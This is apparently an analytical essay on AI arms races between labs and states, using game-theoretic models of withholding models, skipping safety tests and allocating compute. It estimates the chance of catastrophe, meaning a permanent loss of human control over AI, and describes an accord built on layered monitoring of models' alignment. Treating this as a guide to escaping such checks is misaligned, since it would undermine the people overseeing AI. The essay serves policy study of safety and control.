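The leading American labs already use models they have not released. In August 2026, Anthropic described one that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and producing training data, and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reports that by November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones.

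In Blanken and Lepore's model, technology that a state holds back is useless until fielded. But a lab that holds back its strongest AI model can immediately use it to help build the next one. This makes holding back much more attractive than it was for the British navy, which could not use an unbuilt battleship to design a better one.

Suppose each month of internal use brings the next generation half a week closer. A lab that keeps a model private for eight months then gains four weeks on a rival that gets no such help, even if the rival would never have copied the model. But the lab loses eight months of revenue from it, though it can keep selling its older models. The country also loses whatever its firms and agencies would have done with the better model.

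The labs also give reasons other than copying for holding back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities were dangerous. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release that kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier limited access to its Mythos model. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* cites cost as one obstacle to a general release, because Anthropic called the model "very expensive" to serve and was trying to make it more efficient. As for Model 2, Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory versions of its models that it doesn't intend to release.

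All these motives look much the same from outside, as with the British navy and its submarines, but how a lab withholds a model offers some evidence. A lab that mainly feared copying would have little reason to release Astra broadly and lock away only its cyber abilities, because rivals could still learn from everything else. If cost were the main concern, the lab would release the model once it became cheap to run. Fear of copying may add to the labs' caution, but the public record does not show that it is the main reason.

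Rivals can learn that a model exists even if the lab never releases it. Anthropic itself published the description of Model 2. Chinese labs cannot train on answers they never see, but they can read that a stronger model exists and helps with research. If they respond as states do in Koubi's 1999 model, that news alone could make them work harder. To prevent this, a lab would have to keep the breakthrough secret as well as the model, but a company about to sell shares has to tell investors something about its progress.

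### Whether a laggard should borrow, build or wait

A follower's best response depends partly on how much the leader fields. In the example with a growth factor of 1.2, if the leader fields everything, the follower can reach 2 by copying. Its own research would have brought it only to 1.2, so it could have put that effort into fielding instead. If the leader fields nothing new, the follower can advance only through its own research.

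A leader that keeps its best models to itself therefore gives its rival a reason to move resources from fielding to building. That shift may be welcome to the United States if it worries more about Chinese AI in weapons than about the next Chinese model, but not if its main fear is a China that no longer needs American models. Real labs cannot switch so easily between copying and research, since distillation also takes skilled researchers and a strong starting model.

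For military purposes, a laggard can borrow safely only by obtaining a model it can run itself. A state that pays for access to a foreign lab's model can lose that access overnight. Axios reports that American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. A state that has downloaded an open-weight model, or distilled one of its own, can keep using it whatever the leader does.

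A laggard may also consider skipping the current generation to save its effort for the next. Suppose it can start preparing a borrowed model today, and after four months that model yields 1 unit of benefit a month. Its own next model arrives in month 12 if it puts everything into building, or in month 15 if it also fields the borrowed one. The next model also needs four months of preparation, then yields 3 units a month until month 36.

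| Choice | Borrowed model in use | Next model in use | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the borrowed model | never | months 16–36 | 60 |
| Field it, but learn nothing that helps later | months 4–19 | months 19–36 | 66 |
| Field it and cut later preparation to one month | months 4–16 | months 16–36 | 72 |

These numbers, like those in the other examples, are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. If the state learns nothing from fielding the borrowed model, skipping it is better only when the next model is worth more than five times as much per month. If crews and data links carry over to the next model, the state can put that model into use just as early as if it had skipped, and it also benefits from the borrowed one in the meantime.

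Much of the work of fielding AI probably carries over to the next model. The case for borrowing is even stronger when the model is open-weight, because the state does not have to train it and may delay its own next model by much less than three months. Skipping a generation makes more sense for equipment that a state cannot upgrade, such as drones with a fixed chip.

Britain was right to skip a generation of submarines. France launched the *Gustave-Zédé* in 1893 and needed years of alterations to make it serviceable. Britain built none, let France and the United States pay for the failures, and then bought the American design that worked. Its first boat began sea trials in April 1902, some months before the first American boat of the same design. Britain lost little by waiting, because the early submarines could hardly have fought and no naval war came in the meantime. A state that skips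 today's AI models gives up far more, because these models already work.

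## Why does a race to field reward skipping safety tests?

A state that decides to field an AI system can use it at once or test it first. *Safety testing* means checking a particular system before fielding it, for example to see whether a targeting model mistakes buses for missile launchers. Tests take time, and a rival may already be using a similar system that it hasn't tested.

### The price of a test

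Suppose two equal states compete for a present prize worth 1, which they divide in proportion to what each has fielded. A state that spends 20 percent of the period on a test averages 80 percent of the fielded strength it could have had. If its rival skips the test, the tester gets 0.8/1.8, or 44.4 percent of the prize, instead of the half it would get by also skipping, a loss of 0.056. If the rival tests, a state that skips gets 1/1.8, or 55.6 percent, instead of half, a gain of 0.056.

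Tests also prevent losses, such as crashes, strikes on the wrong target and leaked secrets. Suppose these losses would reduce a state's payoff by 0.04 on average if it skipped the test. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.52 |
| **A skips** | 0.52, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.46 |

Skipping the safety test is each state's best response whatever the other does, so both skip and each gets a payoff of 0.46, although each would get 0.50 if both tested. The states are in this prisoner's dilemma whenever the test prevents an expected loss of less than 0.056. If it prevents more than that, each state tests even if its rival doesn't.

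Shorter tests are easier to justify because the state loses less by running them. The loss is only 0.013 for a test that takes 5 percent of the period, but 0.125 for one that takes 40 percent. The state also loses less if it can keep using an older system during the test. If the old system is three quarters as good as the new one, the loss from a test that takes 20 percent of the period falls from 0.056 to about 0.013. States are therefore most tempted to skip testing when a new model can do something no earlier model could.

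### Long tests and overmatch

The example can also include an overmatch threshold of 1.5 and a later prize of 3, of which each state expects half. If A spends 40 percent of the period on a test and B skips it, B is 1.67 times as strong as A. A loses 0.125 of the present prize and, if overmatch is fatal, also the 1.5 it expected from the later contest, for a total loss of 1.625 out of a payoff of 2. If the test takes only 20 percent of the period, B is 1.25 times as strong, which is below the threshold, so A still loses just 0.056.

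A state is therefore most likely to abandon long tests that bring it near the threshold. For two equal states, the disadvantage of testing jumps when a test takes more than a third of the period. For a state that is already behind, the jump comes with a much shorter test.

| Fielded strength before the test | Longest test A can run without being overmatched |
|---|---|
| A is 1.4 times as strong as B | 52% of the period |
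| The two are equal | 33% |
| B is 1.2 times as strong as A | 20% |
| B is 1.4 times as strong as A | 7% |

The jump is much smaller if overmatch is unlikely to be fatal. If the chance that it is fatal is 1 percent, the loss from the 40 percent test is 0.14 rather than 1.625. If the chance is 10 percent, the loss is 0.275. Nuclear weapons probably keep that chance low for the United States and China, at least with today's AI.

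When progress is faster, the same test takes up more of a model's useful life. A ten-week test takes up 20 percent of that life if the model is current for 50 weeks, but 40 percent if the next model arrives after 25. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a similar problem throughout the economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. Firms can then profit by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked. AI could do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks and create false confidence.

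### Losses for the skipper and losses for both

In the example, a state that skips a test bears the whole loss. If part of the loss falls on its rival, it has less reason to test. Suppose skipping causes an expected loss of 0.08. If the skipper bears all of it, both states test, because 0.08 is more than the 0.056 each would gain by skipping. If half of it falls on the rival, each state counts only its own 0.04 and skips. Each then still loses 0.08, with 0.04 from its own failures and 0.04 from the other's, and ends up with 0.42.

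A drone that crashes into its own base mostly harms the state that fielded it, but a cyberweapon that escapes harms other countries too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, putting Americans and people elsewhere at risk.

States sometimes accept large private losses too. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets. Some of these accidents presumably came from training so many new pilots, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from skipping tests, but it shows how much loss a country may accept when it thinks being late would be worse.

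When one state's AI failure would harm both, each also has an interest in the other's safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains if its rival loses control of AI far more capable than people. A state might therefore want to give its rival a better safety test, even while trying to beat it.

### How a lead pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and every precaution sets a team back. A state with a system ready to field faces the same trade-off.

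Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

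If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

safety = lead / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, so that it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of almost 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 percent chance of getting 0.4, which is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with almost 0.3, more than the 0.24 it would get by losing, and it would cut corners to do so. A lead of 0.6 would allow the leader to take every precaution.

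The table gives the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
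| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity makes the race safer and more teams make it more dangerous, though extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and *μ* is large enough. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know they are close in capability both cut their precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low, and a low-capability team wins only if the other team's capability is low too.

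In the model, the winner's safety depends on a single choice at the start, and the team with the higher score always wins. Real tests and races are less predictable.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of these assumptions but let luck play a part. Their contest function calculates each state's chance of winning from the difference between the two states' performance, and a decisiveness parameter sets how much a lead counts. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20.

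More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge raises the risk when decisiveness is above about 6 and lowers it below that. In less decisive races, it mainly shows states that they are far apart, so they compete less hard.

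Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet government might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its true numbers.

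This history suggests that false beliefs can speed up a race, but it is weak evidence about safety tests because the missile numbers measure how fast the two countries built. The atomic bomb is a closer example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists found the danger improbable and went ahead with the first explosion in 1945, although some were still worried. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

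In the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner's precautions affect safety. But in a race to field AI, both states may be using dangerous systems at the same time, so they also let the loser's precautions count. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions contribute equally to safety, each chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, unless the risk was low enough for full precautions.

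Even a test result can help a rival, by revealing a lab's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a lab that tests its AI and is more likely to find a dangerous capability if it has reached a technical milestone. If the lab reports the danger, a second lab learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that its competitor has probably made progress. The second lab becomes keener to hurry if the news of that progress matters more to it than the added risk. Governments that want labs to publish test results could reduce this problem by asking for the danger and the remedy while letting labs keep their technical progress confidential, though it may be hard to describe the danger and remedy without revealing the progress.

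### Laggards, and technology that is only partly safe

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues let states wait. In each period, two states choose whether to use a new technology now, use a weaker version that they understand well, or wait until they understand the new one better. Their knowledge has three levels and rises by chance over time, and a state at the top level can use the technology without risking disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, so a disaster is worse than defeat.

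Suppose that the states are tied at the middle level, *e* is 0.6, and the weaker version has an even chance of settling the race, whether through victory or disaster. If both states wait, each has an even chance of losing later, which is worth −0.3. Using the weaker version now is better only if its chance of causing a disaster is below 15 percent. At 15 percent, using it also loses 0.3 on average, with 0.15 from disasters and 0.15 from the half of cases in which the race continues. Above that, both states wait until they have learned how to use the technology safely.

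A state that has fallen behind to the lowest level of knowledge has no weaker version of the AI that it understands well, so fielding any AI means taking the full risk. It waits if enmity is low or its technology is too poor to win, and takes the risk if enmity is high and the technology is good enough. The race can then be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level, because a laggard that catches up can compete without taking such a large risk.

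In a race to field AI, the most worrying rival is therefore one that is behind but still has a chance. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can win. Armstrong and colleagues' formula seems to suggest the opposite, since a larger lead makes the leader safer. But in their model, the most capable team can always respond to the laggard by lowering its own safety just enough to win, so the laggard's risk-taking never decides the race.

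In the same model, safety work that makes the technology less dangerous can make an eventual disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state leads and the other lags, and the most capable version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If that chance is above about 20 percent, neither state uses the technology at this stage in the safest equilibrium. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard waits. Below 17 percent, both use the most capable version they have. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 percent can therefore increase the overall risk, because both states then take a risk they had been avoiding.

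This suggests that a quick test can be worse than no test if it finds only the easy faults and gives commanders the confidence to field a system that is still dangerous. But this can happen only if states are holding back because of the danger. If they are already fielding their most capable systems, which is more likely when enmity is high, any improvement in safety reduces the risk.

### Waiting, and the fear of coming second

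Uncertainty about a new technology is normally a reason to wait. Suppose fielding a system costs 10, which a state cannot recover. The system has an even chance of working, and is worth 24 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Fielding it now has an expected value of 12 − 10, or 2. If the state first runs a test that reveals whether the system works, it pays the 10 only if it does, so the expected value is half of 24 − 10, or 7.

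Greater uncertainty makes the test more valuable. If the system would be worth 48 but has only a one-in-four chance of working, fielding it now is worth 2, while testing it first is worth 9.5. Economists call the ability to decide later a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

A rival can reverse this conclusion. Suppose that in the first case the rival might field its own system during the test, take the whole prize and leave the state 10 worse off. The test is then worth 7 if the rival holds back and −10 if it doesn't. If the chance of being beaten is above 29 percent, the state does better to skip the test.

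Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that would harm both states. The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. The first state to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

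leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

Suppose that *π* is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and *V* is 30. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6. The follower's is −20, because it would also suffer from a disaster but has no chance of the prize. Each state therefore prefers to lead, even though it expects a loss.

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be. The table shows, from three points of view, how large the prize must be to justify deployment.

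| Cost of disaster to each state | For a state that fears its rival will deploy | For a state with no rival to fear | For the two states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. This range widens as the potential disaster gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it becomes less willing to strike first as the potential war gets more destructive.

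The pressure is even stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. By deploying first, it expects to avoid a 10-point increase in the chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. Avoiding that increase is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy for any prize, however small. Both states can believe this about each other, though at most one can be right.

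In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and a disaster becomes more likely if one of them reaches AGI. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

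Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. The number of firms determines whether it also makes the race more dangerous. With only a few firms, extra resources can improve safety, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A race between two countries involves more than two competitors, because each country has several labs that also compete with one another.

### Whether one state's caution affects the other

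Tan's result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if a state waits, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. If both states waited, neither would lose the 6 that the leader loses in the example, and they could use the time to make the AGI safer. *D* would then matter again, because deploying would create a risk that did not otherwise exist.

Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, a state has to take its rival's acceleration for granted. But other models let states respond to each other's caution. Tan describes one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint by both sides can last if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. According to Gan's summary of *Cooperating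 against Catastrophe*, low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out.

The prospect of a shared disaster deters a state except to the extent that its rival would have caused the disaster anyway. That is plausible in the last days before a breakthrough that both sides are about to make. It is much less plausible when a state is deciding whether to spend two months testing a targeting system, because the rival's systems would not cause the same accidents as the state's own untested system.

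The winner-takes-all assumption is also too strong for today's models. If the follower in the example kept 40 percent of the prize, the threshold for deploying out of fear would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, which matches the best threshold for the two states together. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones for years, so coming second has not meant losing everything. The Lowy Institute published a version of the argument for general readers that places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region already. For that to be true, they would have to expect both a high chance of catastrophe and the loss of their sovereignty if they came second. That describes what they might fear from a future generation better than it describes the systems they are fielding now.

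A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys would not cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to be 2*D* to make a state as careful as the two states together would want, because it has to account for the harm to both. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still help. A government could impose one on its own companies, but no authority could impose one on the United States or China.

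### Why states still test

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the claim, made by some advocates of racing, that a country becomes more secure by moving ahead without safety measures. Its argument starts from harms that are already visible, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and misinformation. The race itself also gives a state good reasons to run safety tests.

Unreliable systems, such as drones that keep missing their targets, fight badly, so a state can have a reason to test them even without an international agreement. In the example with a 20 percent test, a tested system gives a state 80 percent of full strength over the period. If an untested system works less than 80 percent as well as a tested one, testing makes the state stronger, even before counting accidents.

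A state racing to field AI has much more reason to keep some tests than others. Trials that show whether a system hits its target, keeps its data link and runs in bad weather improve its everyday performance. A search for a fault that appears once in 10,000 missions, or one that mostly harms other countries, adds almost nothing to fielded strength. Under pressure, the state is likely to keep the performance trials and drop the search for rare or shared disasters, so its testing program may look thorough while leaving out the tests that matter most to everyone else.

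In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that deploys first and fails without causing a disaster also gives its rival a chance to try next. With an overmatch threshold, the damage can be severe. Suppose a crippling fault would weaken a state so much that it lost the 1.5 it expects from the later contest. Skipping the 20 percent test gains it 0.056, so it should test if testing lowers the chance of such a fault by about 4 percentage points or more. But this doesn't justify a test so long that it would itself let the rival reach the threshold.

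People may not weigh private risks as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined such risks, and its main result, given in the title, suggests that falling behind makes people gamble even when they would bear the loss themselves.

A large lead gives a state time to test. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, and in the overmatch example, a state 1.4 times as strong as its rival can spend half the period on a test. Tan expects a leader to become cautious again if reliable monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. The same monitoring becomes dangerous near the end of the race, because a trailing state that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense.

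The United States leads China by about six months, so a ten-week test would use up somewhat more than a third of that lead. That delay seems acceptable for the country, but it may not be for an American lab. Unless its American competitors have to run the same test, the lab loses customers to them long before a Chinese lab catches up.

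## Is a race to build the next generation safer or riskier than a race to field?

Safety tests look for faults in a system that already exists. In a race to build the next generation, a lab could also train a model it cannot control before anyone has learned how to prevent this. Safety research can reduce that danger because what researchers learn from one model also helps make later ones safer. Whether a race to build is riskier than a race to field depends largely on how fast this knowledge grows and how much time researchers get.

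### The danger of using a model and the danger of building a stronger one

*State hazard* is the danger that builds up for every month a model of a given capability is in use. The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to do serious harm. *Step hazard* is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Gan credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and puts both hazards into one formula:

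hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace of progress] × e^(−*S*).

Here *F* is the capability of the best model, *h*(*F*) is the state hazard per month at that capability, and *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves both hazards. In Gan's scenario, a lab that puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research halves the hazard about every eight months, for any given capability and pace.

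A catastrophe in these models is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan calculates its probability from the sum of the monthly hazards. Twelve months at 2 percent each add up to 0.24, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 percent.

At full speed, the lab has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the scenario's 18 months of development. The AI Futures Project based this number on judgment, not data. Gan assumes that half of the danger is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

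Many experts would put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent, and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent instead of 75. The percentages below follow from the scenario's inputs and are not forecasts.

### When slowing down helps

A state that moves compute from building to fielding reaches each level of capability later. Safety researchers then have more time to prepare for that level, but models also stay in use longer before better ones replace them. At full speed in Gan's scenario, one more month of delay lowers total hazard on balance, because it removes 0.108 through extra learning and adds 0.026 through longer exposure.

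Timing can reverse this. Suppose a lab stops building for 12 months but keeps using its best model and doing its usual safety research. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period, calculated with Gan's formulas.

| When the pause starts | Safety research continues | Researchers learn nothing during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Month 0 | 40% | 76% |
| Month 15 | 67% | 87% |
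| Month 17 | 90% | 97% |

The 40 percent in the second row is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan used to set how productive safety research is. The later rows follow from the formulas. An early pause helps a great deal because the model in use is still fairly weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead. If the lab paused in month 17, it would spend a year with a very dangerous model to make the last month of development safer. Even a short pause adds danger if it comes after about month 16.

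This calculation assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same at every stage and that the danger ends when development ends. A late pause would look better if stronger models made safety research much more productive, or if the final model remained dangerous for years.

Without any safety learning, delay only adds danger, and Gan finds that neither racing labs nor a planner acting for all of them would slow down. Even with some learning, slowing down may not help. In an example with about 15 percent of compute in safety research, Gan calculates that slowing capability research stops reducing the danger if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the case for slowing down depends partly on a guess about it.

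### What the state does with the chips

The benefit of building more slowly also depends on where the chips go. At full speed, the lab devotes 50 percent of its chips to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. The table shows the results, again by Gan's formulas, if the lab uses a different split for the whole period.

| Change from full speed | Chance of catastrophe |
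|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 25 points from building to fielding | 66% |
| The same, if state hazard rises in proportion to fielding | 75% |
| 25 points from building to safety research | 29% |
| 5 points from safety research to fielding | 94% |

In the second row, the final model arrives about four months later, which gives safety researchers a little more time. But Gan's state hazard depends only on a model's capability, not on how widely people use it. If state hazard also rose in proportion to the lab's fielding share, which goes from 45 to 70 percent, the wider use would cancel the benefit of the delay. The hazard could rise even faster if the extra chips ran weapons or power grids, where a model has more ways to do harm than it does when answering customers' questions.

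Moving the same chips to safety research does far more good, and taking them from safety research is the most dangerous choice in the table. A government that urgently wants to field more AI may still find that choice attractive, because it gives the armed forces more AI this year without delaying the next model. The damage comes later, when the lab trains stronger models with less knowledge of how to control them.

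### Whether customers or capability research should pay for safety

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from its customers or from capability research. Gan considers a regulator that wants the lowest chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose.

Taking the compute from capability research delays new models and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. In the baseline, each point of compute taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. However, the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will free up when development ends.

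The better source of compute depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. The compute should come from customers if they will have more than 63.5 percent of the total after development ends, and otherwise from capability research. If customers can use every freed chip, their share rises to 95 percent, and taking compute from them removes about a third more hazard for each unit of service they lose than taking it from capability research. If they can use none of the freed chips, their share stays at 45 percent, and capability research is the better source by about the same margin.

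In Gan's main example, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the lab uses the freed compute early for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder scenario. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

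Early safety research is worth more because it reduces every hazard that follows. Customers also lose less, since the chips they give up would have been running weaker models. A state in a race can get most of the benefit without falling behind in building the next generation, but it has to act before the danger is obvious.

The best source of chips for safety work may be different for a real lab. In the baseline, taking them from customers is better only if capability research uses less than about 64 percent of compute. Gan puts Anthropic above that level and concludes that its capability research should give up the chips, but the 73 percent figure from Anthropic's accounts also includes free users and safety research. A stricter safety program also strengthens the case for taking chips from capability research, because losing each further chip hurts customers more when they have few left.

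A state's AI serves soldiers as well as civilians. If a rival is close to the overmatch threshold, the state cannot safely take compute from the systems that protect it, but it could take some from civilian users or from building the next generation. Maven uses few chips, which suggests that this would rarely be a problem with today's military AI.

### Why competing labs leave so little time

Rivals may not split their compute in the way that would be best for all of them. In Gan's model of competition, three labs each decide how much of their compute to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

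The three racing labs finish development in 18 months. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three to maximize their combined payoff, development would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

Gan traces this difference to two forces. One is the contest for the prize, in which a lab gains by finishing before the others even though its speed does not make the prize larger. The other is the *hazard externality*, in which a lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but the other two labs bear two thirds of the expected loss from the danger it adds. The table shows what the labs would do if either force were absent.

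| Forces at work | Compute for capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the same gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in the scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

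The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much incentive to speed up. Attributing 91 percent of the problem to the contest is therefore misleading. A policy that weakened either force would also weaken the other's effect.

Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until that was their best choice, so the 18-month figure is not a prediction of the model. The 69-month figure is even less realistic because the combined payoff leaves out what customers gain from better AI, and the model includes no foreign rival that could overtake the labs while they wait. If the rule could delay development by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47 percent.

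The model's other results are more useful for comparing races. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four, because each lab races harder when it has more rivals to take the prize from. One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs slows to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk is still 57 percent.

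Sharing research could slow the labs without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would bear the full danger of speeding up. In the model, they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. But labs publish late and withhold much of what they find. Their findings would also reach foreign rivals, so a government that feared China's next model would be unlikely to accept such a policy.

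### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not only about future systems.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". The pact calls for four layers of checks at each company. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then examines the company, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The pact is voluntary and has no penalties, but it mentions that the government may later make these steps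 law.

The companies have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met with them in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for hiring the auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still make the race somewhat safer. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 46 percent. But a safer race makes delay less valuable, so they would raise capability research to 75 percent, and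 the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

Turning the accord into law would make the checks compulsory, but each lab could still choose its speed. The checks mainly apply to particular models, so they do more to protect the tests threatened by a race to field than the time used up by a race to build. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a lab to wait, but Gan's model does not cover that possibility or how well the audits would work.

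### When the racers are states

Gan's players are firms, and a government could impose a common rule on them. The United States and China would have to agree to such a rule, because nobody can impose one on them.

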